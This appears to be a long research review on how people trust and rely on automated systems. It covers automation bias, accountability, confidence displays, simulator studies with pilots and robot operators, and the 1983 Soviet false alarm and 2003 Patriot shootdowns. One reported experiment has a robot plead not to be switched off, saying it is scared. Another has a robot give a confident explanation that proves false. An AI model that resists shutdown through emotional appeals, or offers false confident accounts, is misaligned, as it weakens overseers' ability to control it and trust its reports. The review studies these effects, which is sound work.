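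If handing over responsibility causes such errors, making people answerable for their decisions should reduce them. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same link for students and commercial pilots. The researchers did not control which pilots felt accountable, so careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

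Imposed accountability did seem to help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as further evidence that accountability can improve performance. He also notes that there is little research on accountability in work with automation, and doubts whether the older findings apply to current systems.

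The effect of accountability probably depends on what people have to justify. An operator has a reason to look at the camera image if she must explain why she believed the robot, but a reason to skip it if she must explain a late arrival. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources alongside an AI agent, and those who expected to justify their strategy shared more with it. Whether sharing more is an improvement depends on the task. Lerner (2003) reviewed research on accountability in general and concluded that it can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse.

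### Blame for obeying and for overruling

Accountability can worsen decisions if others judge the user unfairly. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that when a system is far more capable than its user, managers and other observers may overestimate how much the user contributed. They may then blame her for a bad outcome even though she was right to trust the system.

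Involving an AI can also reduce blame. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input diluted users' perceived responsibility for racially biased decisions. The two findings are compatible, because a user may get less blame than if she had decided alone but still more than her contribution warrants.

Courts have been reluctant to excuse people for believing a machine. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes how courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for submitting citations that an AI had invented, treating these as failures to check rather than excusable errors by a tool. When Air Canada's chatbot gave misleading information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

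An operator who overrules a machine has a different problem, which is that nobody knows what the machine would have done. If she takes over from a robot that reported "ready" and she then fails, the log contains the robot's report, and nobody can show that the robot would have failed too. If she succeeds, nobody learns whether she prevented a failure.

Fear of blame can therefore change her decision without changing what she believes about the robot. Suppose she completes 75% of crossings by hand and every failure is equally bad for the survivors. If she wants to protect herself from blame, she will multiply each chance of failure by the blame she expects for it. The table uses the two imaginary systems from earlier.

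| Report | Robot fails | She fails by hand | Choice with fewer failures | Blame that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ready" from System A | 34% | 25% | Drive by hand | About 1.4 times as much for failing after overruling as for failing after obeying |
| "Ready" from System B | 13% | 25% | Send the robot | About twice as much for failing after obeying as for failing after overruling |

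A commander who blames people harshly for overruling the robot encourages them to rely too much on System A, while harsh blame for obeying it encourages them to rely too little on System B. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* suggests showing both users and observers how well the system performs and how much the human contributes. In this example, that would mean judging her by the 13% and the 25%, regardless of how the crossing turned out.

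### Colleagues, orders and targets

Adding a second person did little to reduce errors in another of Skitka's experiments. In it, 48 students flew the simulated aircraft alone and 48 pairs flew it as pilot and co-pilot. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events and followed about as many wrong instructions as the individuals. But the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they could not give the instruments their full attention.

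Telling students to check the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce errors either. Some learned in training that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events.

Being with others can also make people more willing to do what a machine asks. Harvard SEAS's *Automaton we trust* describes how Serena Booth, a researcher, placed a robot outside a student residence and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Individuals did so in 19% of trials and groups in 71%. Part of this difference arises because the robot needed only one willing person. If each person independently had a 19% chance of helping, a group of three would admit the robot 47% of the time and a group of six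 72%. Unless the groups were about that large, being with others probably made people more willing to help.

People can treat a machine as an authority. Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015) found in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* that about half of participants continued a tedious task under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's physical form and apparent autonomy made no detectable difference, and the researchers suggest its perceived authority may matter more.

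A usage target can force people to ignore a system's warnings. System B reports "ready" before 620 of 1,000 jobs and fails on 80 of those 620. If managers require operators to use it for 700 jobs, they must also use it on 80 jobs for which it reported "not ready", and it will fail on about 67 of them. An operator who succeeds 75% of the time by hand would have failed on only 20. The target would also make the system look popular, although the extra use would not show whether operators believed its reports.

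### An organisation's endorsement

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research on AI advisers that people encounter through an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's reference tool. They found few direct studies of how people treat false answers from such systems in real settings. They argue that promoting a tool as reliable or vetted encourages people to assume its output has been checked. This is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence in their review comes from other kinds of AI assistance.

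An employer's endorsement can be good evidence if the employer has tested the system on similar jobs. If the employer is only repeating the vendor's claims, an operator who counts both counts the same evidence twice. Vendors' evidence may also be selective. Blanchard and colleagues cite Evolv Technologies, which settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2024. Evolv had marketed an AI security scanner as a weapons detector, but the scanner failed to detect handguns. The company had also removed negative findings from a report it commissioned.

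Organisations often add a warning that their system can make mistakes. In one randomised trial in the review, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Like a base rate, such a warning is the same for every answer, so it can't show people which answers to check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats organisations as one of three influences on automation bias, alongside users and technical design.

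### Warmth and humanlike presentation

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's warmth affects how people use its answers. They asked 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each participant saw answers from either a warm chatbot or a neutral one, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could look for the answer elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

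People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, but warmth seems to have had little direct effect on whether they checked an answer. That depended mainly on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some participants always checked, in some cases because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot, while others never did. Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy and searching the web did not, but participants chose their own sources, so other differences between the participants could explain this.

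Other research on manner is mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, and another in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots. A review by Blanchard and colleagues includes an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in which politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's false answers. Politeness may leave people freer to disagree than warmth does, because disagreeing with a warm system may feel unfriendly.

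How others describe a system can also change what people believe about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, while a fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups.

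In a follow-up with 604 people, the researchers also tested reliance on a language model's answers to factual questions. The machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. This is better than a general loss of trust, because a contradiction is a sign that something may be wrong. The videos were about language models in general and included no claim that a particular model was fit for a task.

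### Unusual requests and objections

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), 40 people came one at a time to a house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so a robot assistant received them. The robot worked properly for some participants and made obvious mistakes for others. It then made unusual requests, asking them to throw away unopened letters, log in to a password-protected laptop and pour orange juice into a plant pot.

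Participants who saw the robot make mistakes thought it was less reliable and trustworthy than the others did, but they complied about as often. According to the Cision press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, almost 90% followed the robot's instructions. Compliance varied with the request, and only 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. Salem and colleagues found that compliance depended on whether people could undo what the robot asked for.

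Some participants may have assumed that the absent friend wanted these things done, or that the researchers would not let them cause real damage. The requests also did not depend on the robot's competence. The study is therefore better evidence that people can follow a robot's requests after losing confidence in it than that they would believe its claim to be fit for a dangerous job.

A robot's objection can also make people reluctant to switch it off. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled. A voice then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose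 robot stayed silent. Some left it on because they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will, and others because they were curious or afraid of doing something wrong.

The robot had told jokes and talked about itself with half of the participants and kept strictly to the task with the rest. The robot's manner made no significant difference to whether people left it on. But among people who switched off an objecting robot, those who had worked with the businesslike one hesitated for 14 seconds on average, compared with 6 seconds for the friendly one. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea conflicted with the impression people had formed of the businesslike robot. A surprising objection could therefore delay an operator who needs to take over quickly, even if she isn't fond of the robot.

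These participants lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and its plea contained no information about a task. The operator of the rescue robot would have a reason to reconsider if it objected that it had found a clear route, but not if it displayed only fear or disappointment, because neither is evidence about its chances of reaching the survivors.

People may also set aside their reluctance when another person tells them to. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and colleagues that repeated Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. Every participant gave the robot the maximum electric shock when the experimenter urged them on, although many showed compassion for it.

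### Social reasons for rejecting a sound claim

A skilled operator may not want to admit that a robot can do her job. Pride could make her overrate herself or underrate the machine when she weighs her trust in it against her self-confidence, as Lee and Moray describe. The radiologists in the earlier study gave an AI's advice far too little weight, but that result doesn't show whether pride was the reason.

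*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* notes that users of a much more capable system may correctly feel that they contribute little, and may then intervene more than necessary and make the results worse. Some may want to show that they are still needed, or they may be bored or afraid of being blamed for doing nothing.

An operator who fears that the robot will replace her has an interest in its failure, much as a developer paid for each use has an interest in exaggerating its abilities. Her complaints about the robot are then weaker evidence, because she would have a reason to make them even if it worked well. She could also damage its record without reporting anything false, by sending it only into the hardest buildings. A manager comparing their success rates would need to know which buildings each had crossed.

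Distrust of a vendor is a good reason to discount its claims but a poor reason to discount results that operators have recorded themselves. If they have logged System B's reports and outcomes, its "ready" has the same likelihood ratio whether or not they trust the company, though the log would become less useful if the vendor changed the software. General distrust of AI also offers limited protection. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which an attempt to discredit AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

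A crew's memory of one failure can help an operator, who may never see a rare failure herself. But people are more likely to retell a failure than a successful crossing, and several colleagues may describe the same failure. Suppose the operator believes that a robot succeeds 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen nine outcomes. The updating formula from earlier then gives these results.

| What she hears | What she then believes |
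|---|---|
| One failure | 81% |
| The same failure from three colleagues, counted as three failures | 68% |
| The full record of 50 crossings, including the one failure | 97% |

If she completes 75% of crossings by hand, she would stop using the robot only after counting the one failure three times. The story may also leave out what the robot reported beforehand, in which case she can't use it to judge the robot's reports.

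### How strong the evidence is

The finding with the broadest support is that people can lose trust in a machine without relying on it less. It appears in Salem and colleagues' study and in Klingbeil and colleagues' work on AI advice, and the staged evacuation is consistent with it. An exception is the later evacuation simulation, where most people did not follow a robot that had taken a poor route.

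Students and pilots who felt more accountable made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and much of the work comes from one group of researchers. Experiments that made people accountable had inconsistent results. The finding that a second crew member did not reduce errors comes from one experiment with students. Skitka reports that pairs of pilots made the same kinds of error in a related study, which had no pilots working alone for comparison.

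Chen and colleagues replicated the effect of the companion video nine months later, but the evidence that the machine video affects reliance comes only from the second study. They recruited the first group online, as Yazan and colleagues did for their study of warmth. These participants had little or nothing to lose by accepting a wrong answer, so it is unclear how much a warm manner would influence someone responsible for a rescue.

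The findings about the robot's plea, the request at the student residence and the tedious task each come from a single experiment. The plea had a large effect that chance is unlikely to explain, but Horstmann and colleagues tested only one robot and one wording. The evidence for the social causes of rejection is weaker still. The effects of pride and fear of replacement are inferences from people's incentives or from experiments with other aims, and the figures for blame, targets and retold failures are calculations. These inferences and calculations show how social pressures could change a decision, but not how often they do in working teams.

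## Experiments with pilots, soldiers and robot operators

Most of the people in the studies so far answered quiz questions, judged photographs or guessed incomes, and a wrong choice had little effect on them. Other researchers have shown a machine's account of its own fitness to people flying a simulated aircraft through ice, scouting a simulated town or steering a simulated robot around craters. Nobody was in danger in these experiments either, but a bad decision could end the run, as it could end the rescue operator's mission. Few participants did such work for a living. The icing experiments used pilots, one survey used military cadets, and the rest used students, online workers or the general public.

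### Pilots flying into ice

Ice can make an aircraft stall, meaning it loses lift. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 saw a display of the aid's confidence in its ability to do its job, which changed as conditions did.

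The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working. Overall reliability was the same for every approach, like Robot A's constant 70%.

The reversals suggest how a changing display might help during a task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct response has no visible effect in the first few seconds 30% of the time, and a wrong response 90% of the time. A pilot knows only that the aid is right in 80% of encounters. She follows its advice and sees no effect, so the chance that the advice was wrong rises from 20% to 43%. If waiting and reversing are equally risky, she should wait. But if the display shows 50% confidence for this encounter, seeing no effect raises the chance that the advice was wrong from 50% to 75%, and she should reverse.

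The pilots with the changing display also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, even though the researchers had told the other group the aid's overall reliability. People apparently revise a reliability figure they've been given once they start to see an aid succeed and fail.

Both groups had the aid, so the experiment measured what changing confidence adds to an aid, not whether pilots do better with an aid than without one. Another icing experiment made that second comparison with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display, which showed what action to take. Accurate information from either display helped. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and unfamiliar icing conditions.

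An aid therefore has to be right often enough to make up for the harm it does when it is wrong. Suppose that in every 100 encounters, compared with flying unaided, correct advice prevents 10 stalls, a wrong command causes 30 extra stalls and a wrong status report causes 15. The command display is worth having only if it is right more than 75% of the time, while the status display has to be right more than 60% of the time. A robot that displays "ready" is giving a status report, and one that displays "switch to automatic" is giving a command. The command may be easier to act on in a hurry, but it gives the operator less reason to look at the camera image first.

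With only nine or 15 pilots in each group, a few unusually good ones could have affected the results. The pilots also met ice repeatedly in a short session, so they had more reason to expect trouble than on an ordinary flight.

### A robot among craters

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online for the 2022 experiment in which the rescue robot reported "good confidence". Participants had to get a simulated robot across a map 31 squares long and eight wide, most of which was dark until the robot explored it. They could drive by hand, let the robot drive itself or abandon the task. Debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the task whoever was driving.

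Some participants saw informed reports, which the robot's software based on 100 simulated crossings, while others saw reports that the software picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks with no report. The robot drove well for some participants and made random moves about half the time for others. Nobody knew in advance which kind of robot or report they had.

Fewer tasks ended in failure with informed reports than with no reports. Conlon and colleagues call this association moderate and report its strength as a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test result and number of tasks imply about 0.15. The test also treats 904 tasks as independent, although each participant did several, so the result looks more certain than it is.

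Participants also abandoned more tasks when the robot gave a report. This may have been sensible under the scoring rules. They started each task with five points towards a cash bonus, and lost all five if the robot fell into a crater, three if they gave up, and a tenth of a point for every step they drove by hand. Giving up therefore left them with two points, the same as driving 30 steps by hand, so they had little to gain by driving a long crossing themselves. Letting the robot drive was better than giving up only if it had more than a 40% chance of success.

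In a real rescue, abandoning the crossing could leave survivors in the building. A robot that displayed "very bad" before every crossing would probably also reduce failures, because more operators would give up. The rise in abandoned tasks therefore matters, since a fall in failures is good evidence of better decisions only if successes don't fall too.

Conlon and colleagues measured reliance by counting how many steps the robot and the participant each took. Participants drove by hand more after a report of "bad" or "very bad" than after higher ratings, though some still let the robot drive. They tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. The researchers left random reports out of their comparison of outcomes, so it is unclear whether a misleading report led to more failures than no report.

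Some of the informed reports may also have been misleading. According to the researchers' description, the simulations behind each report assumed that the robot would follow its driving plan. The robot that moved at random half the time did not, so its reports would have been too optimistic. Reports that accounted for the bad driving might have helped participants more.

Although the reports changed whether the person or the robot drove, stated trust was only slightly higher with informed reports than with none, and the difference could be due to chance. Good driving raised stated trust by at least one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire, which asked about capability and reliability, led people to rate the robot's driving rather than its assessment of itself.

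Later that year, in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) found a clearer rise in trust when the robot assessed itself. The self-assessments also improved performance and helped operators choose when to let the robot drive. This too was an online navigation study, so it doesn't show how operators would respond to a physical robot.

### A scout with a faulty camera

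In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), participants worked with a simulated robot to search a town of eight buildings in each of three missions. The robot scanned each building for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and reported whether it was safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off took about a minute, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to start the town again.

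One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it called some dangerous buildings safe. Each participant saw the robot's verdict alone, with a confidence figure such as 78%, or with what each sensor had detected. The table shows the averages for the 140 people whose data the researchers analysed.

| Robot | Information | Followed its advice | Decided correctly | Missions completed |
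|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera | Verdict only | 74% | 72% | 52% |
| Faulty camera | Verdict and confidence | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Faulty camera | Verdict and sensor reports | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Always right | Verdict only | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Always right | Verdict and confidence | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| Always right | Verdict and sensor reports | 93% | 93% | 92% |

Both kinds of extra information greatly improved decisions and mission success with the faulty robot, but none of the differences was statistically significant with the robot that was always right.

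The faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, so someone who always followed it would have decided correctly about 83% of the time. People who saw only its verdicts did worse than that, while people who also saw its confidence did better. Seeing the confidence figures did not significantly change how often people followed the robot, so the benefit probably came largely from choosing better when to follow it.

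The confidence figure was so useful because it let people skip the gear at buildings where the robot was very likely to be right. If putting on the gear takes one minute and starting again adds ten, the gear is worth wearing whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. At least one in six of the faulty robot's "safe" verdicts was wrong, so someone who saw only the verdict should have worn the gear every time, and the robot would have saved them no time.

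Wang and colleagues designed the simulation so that the robot's confidence figure tended to be low when the robot was wrong. Its chemical sensor and microphone still worked, so their readings sometimes contradicted the camera, which lowered the robot's confidence. If the gunmen had been silent, the microphone readings might not have contradicted the camera, and the robot could have been both wrong and confident.

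Trust ratings were less informative. On a seven-point scale, people who saw only verdicts rated the faulty robot 4.31. Those who saw its confidence rated it 6.15, almost the same as the 6.18 given to the perfect robot with the same display. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra information made the faulty robot more useful, which is a good reason to trust it more. But the ratings alone would not have shown that one of the robots had a broken camera.

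People who saw the confidence figure also felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage does not explain this. The sensor reports helped people decide what to wear about as much as the confidence figure did, and they could also show someone which sensor to repair. Wang and colleagues contrast both with earlier work by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people learned beforehand why an aid might make mistakes. That explanation could give people a reason to excuse a mistake, but it could not help them recognise one.

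Each version of the robot had between 18 and 31 participants. Only one of the 140 was on active military service, and three had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue.

### Confidence that a target is there

A confidence figure can also give the chance that something is in a picture. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, by Spain and Bliss, describes an experiment in which 41 students looked for an enemy target in simulated radar images, each shown for one second. After each image, the students either saw an aid's estimate of a 25%, 50% or 75% chance that a target was present, or got no help. The estimates were perfectly calibrated, so 75% of the images rated at 75%, for example, did contain a target. Students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

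A false alarm here means reporting a target in an image that has none. The table shows how often this happened.

| Aid's confidence that a target was present | False alarms, clear images | False alarms, poor images |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26% | 41% |
| 50% | 40% | 58% |
| 75% | 63% | 81% |
| No aid | 36% | 57% |

Spain and Bliss compare the rise in false alarms to automation bias, but the figures alone don't establish that bias. When a target is more likely, people should need less evidence of their own before reporting one. They will then report more real targets and also raise more false alarms.

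When the aid gave a 75% chance of a target, a student who always reported one would have been right 75% of the time. The published averages imply that students were right on about 70% of the clear images and 64% of the poor ones. With the poor images, they reported a target about as often when there was none as when there was one, so looking at the images themselves didn't make them more accurate, yet they overruled the aid on about a fifth of them. At this confidence level, they seem to have relied too much on themselves, like the online participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

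Spain and Bliss also told one group that the aid was highly advanced and had superior test scores, and the other group that it was obsolete and had inferior ones. The aid's figures were equally accurate in both groups. With poor images and a 50% rating, students with the "expert" aid reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images on average, compared with 12.8 for the "novice" aid. The gap was similar at 75%, but there was none at 25%. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. People may depend more on a system's reputation when they can see little for themselves, which is also when they are least able to notice that it is undeserved.

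A confidence display can also have no effect. In a pair of studies on decision-support systems, changing how a display presented the system's confidence did not change participants' stated or behavioural trust. Participants who saw no confidence information performed about as well as those who did, so those who saw it may have ignored it or relied on the aid's overall reliability. Researchers can't detect this if they compare only display formats, because they have no group without a display. The result also suggests that designers should test a display on the task it is meant for, since confidence information that helps a scout choose protective gear may add little to another decision.

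### A robot that leaves the planned route

A robot may also have to justify something it has already begun to do. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people, mostly university students, follow a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission. They had to reach a drop zone before a supply helicopter did, count barrels that might be bombs, and stay close to the robot for protection. The robot followed the planned route on a training run, crossing a river by a bridge, but turned off the route on the real mission.

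The robot was silent for half of the participants. For the others, it gave regular spoken updates, and at the turn it announced that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. Participants could not see the river at that point. Some then read that they had crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, while others read that it was full of quicksand and the mission had failed.

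Just after the turn, participants who had heard the explanation rated the robot's trustworthiness 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with the silent robot. Trust fell in the silent group but stayed steady in the group that heard the explanation. By the end, the gap between the groups had narrowed to 0.8 points. The outcome mattered more by then, as ratings were 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure. The updates did not make participants count barrels less accurately or report a heavier workload.

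The robot gave the same explanation before success and failure, so participants could not use it to predict the outcome. Nobody could check the robot's claim about the river at the time, and it was wrong for the participants who met quicksand. A false explanation is a reason to doubt the robot's next one, much as readers of the trial transcripts doubted a confident witness after an error. But Kox and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of the explanation depended on the outcome. Participants may have treated the failure as bad luck, or they may have rated the robot in general rather than the truth of its statements.

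The experiment measured trust but could not measure reliance, because participants had to follow the robot. Someone free to refuse might have asked how the robot knew the river was dry, or gone to the bridge alone. Kox and colleagues suggest that robots could ask permission before departing from a plan, and that language models could let people question the robots. They acknowledge that only one group heard a voice, which could have contributed to the difference. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the updates did not affect trust during the training run.

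### The public and the military

Soldiers may form a view of an aid from a briefing before they see it work. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested the effect of such descriptions in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with help from an AI or a human. The researchers described some aids as more thoroughly tested and trained than others. These descriptions were claims about fitness made by someone other than the machine, like a vendor's brochure or the "expert" label in Spain and Bliss's experiment.

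People's decisions depended on how competent the description made an aid sound, how difficult the task was, and how much they trusted AI in general. Their knowledge of AI also mattered. People who knew the least were slightly inclined to reject an AI's help, those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect.

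If that pattern holds for military operators, a short introduction to an AI system could do harm by giving them enough knowledge to feel confident in it but not enough to recognise its mistakes. However, the survey compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through training, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways from people who know little.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the experiment to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's, and they were less prone to distorted judgments. Horowitz and Kahn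 had earlier argued that the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and its academic theme that year was the human and the machine, so cadets may have recognised what the survey was about. The public also answered at least two years before the cadets did, since Horowitz and Kahn had published their results by June 2023. Many people used AI chatbots and saw them make mistakes during that time, so civilians of the same age might also have done better in 2025.

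The cadets were also volunteers. Fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey, for a very small amount of course credit. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today. Neither survey gave participants a confidence figure that varied by case, so the cadets' advantage concerns algorithmic advice in general and may not extend to judging a machine's claims about its own fitness.

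### From simulators to real operations

Self-reports helped most in experiments where they were good guides to success or failure. The scout's confidence fell when its working sensors contradicted the broken one, and the robot on the crater map could simulate the same map it then had to cross. But the coding agents' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment only weakly separated successes from failures. The simulator experiments are therefore better evidence that people can use a good self-report than that showing them current AI systems' reports would help. The results with random reports on the crater map and wrong advice in the cockpit suggest that a poor report can influence people just as easily.

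The experiments also made failures common. The scout with the faulty camera was wrong about one time in six, so a participant would see about four errors in 24 buildings and could learn to watch for low confidence. Lyell and Coiera, whom Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator whose robot almost never fails may stop checking its reported confidence and miss the one low figure that matters, even if the display would have helped her in a simulator.

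One reason researchers make failures common is that rare failures take many more trials to measure. Suppose a confidence display halves the share of crossings in which the robot is lost. If that share is 10% without the display, an experiment needs about 430 crossings with the display and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the share is 1%, the experiment needs about 4,700 of each. A study with 15 pilots in each group could not include that many approaches, so researchers who want to measure rare failures need very long experiments or records from real operations.

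## Cases from real operations

Official inquiries and first-hand accounts describe how people treated a machine's reports when a wrong decision could kill someone. They rarely include a comparison group, and many exist only because something went badly wrong or nearly did. But they record things that simulator studies leave out, such as what an army taught its crews about a weapon over many years.

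### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched a ballistic missile. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel on duty that night, had to pass such reports to Soviet military and political leaders. Within minutes, the system reported four more launches.

The system also rated the reliability of its own alert as "highest", according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. Petrov told TIME in 2015, in an article held by the AI Incident Database, that the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty". The two accounts agree, but both rely on Petrov's memory. Neither includes how often the system gave its highest rating to a false alarm, which is what an operator would most want to know. Petrov said the system's builders had designed it to rule out false alarms.

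Petrov had other reasons for doubt. The main one, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the system reported only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage. He also distrusted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Ground radar would have detected real missiles some minutes later than the satellites, so its clear screen was strong evidence only after those minutes had passed. The four further alerts added little evidence of an attack because they came from the same system as the first.

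A siren was sounding and a red screen displayed the word "launch". Petrov remembered his team as close to panic. Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike. He correctly told his commander that the system was giving false information.

Petrov was far from certain, however. In an Associated Press interview, published by the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he put his confidence at even odds. At 50%, he should still have called the alarm false if reporting a false alarm was a much worse error than dismissing a real attack. The first might have started a nuclear war, while the second would have deprived the leadership of some minutes of warning. But Petrov remembered judging only how reliable the computer's information was. He said he had no time to think about the risk of starting a war, although a film about him had presented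 that concern as his motive.

Some invented figures show how much his outside knowledge could matter. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any night was one in 100,000, the system would detect any real attack, and it gave a false alarm at its highest rating once in ten years. An alarm at that rating would then mean a 3.5% chance of an attack. If one real attack in 20 would begin with only five missiles, and half of all false alarms would show only five, an alarm showing five missiles would mean a chance of about 0.4%. In a crisis that raised the nightly chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm would mean a 27% chance. An officer can therefore have good reason to doubt a very reliable system when it reports a rare enough event, but he needs a realistic view of how rare the event is.

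The case shows that a person can reject an alarm to which a machine assigns its highest confidence by using information the machine didn't have. It doesn't show how good Petrov was at telling true alarms from false ones, because an officer who disbelieved every alarm would have made the same report. It is also unclear what would have happened if he had believed this one. The BBC considers a retaliatory strike almost certain in the political climate of 1983, but Petrov's superiors would have had to order it, and they might have shared his doubts.

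### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks missiles and aircraft and can shoot them down. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar display marked it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system sent a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American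 investigation found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the rules.

The symbol on the display described only the aircraft. The crew's belief that the Patriot could tell a missile from an aircraft came from the Army, which, according to the British inquiry, trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also had limited information about the other aircraft around them.

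The Tornado's crew were also misled about the state of their own aircraft. Ground staff had checked the transponder before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator later checked that its switches were set correctly. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had nevertheless failed, most likely because of a power fault that may not have triggered a cockpit warning. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without a working transponder, but only if they had known about the fault. They had no warning, and no reason to doubt that this meant the transponder was working. The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended changing the installation so that every kind of failure triggered a warning, and testing each aircraft's transponder reply after take-off.

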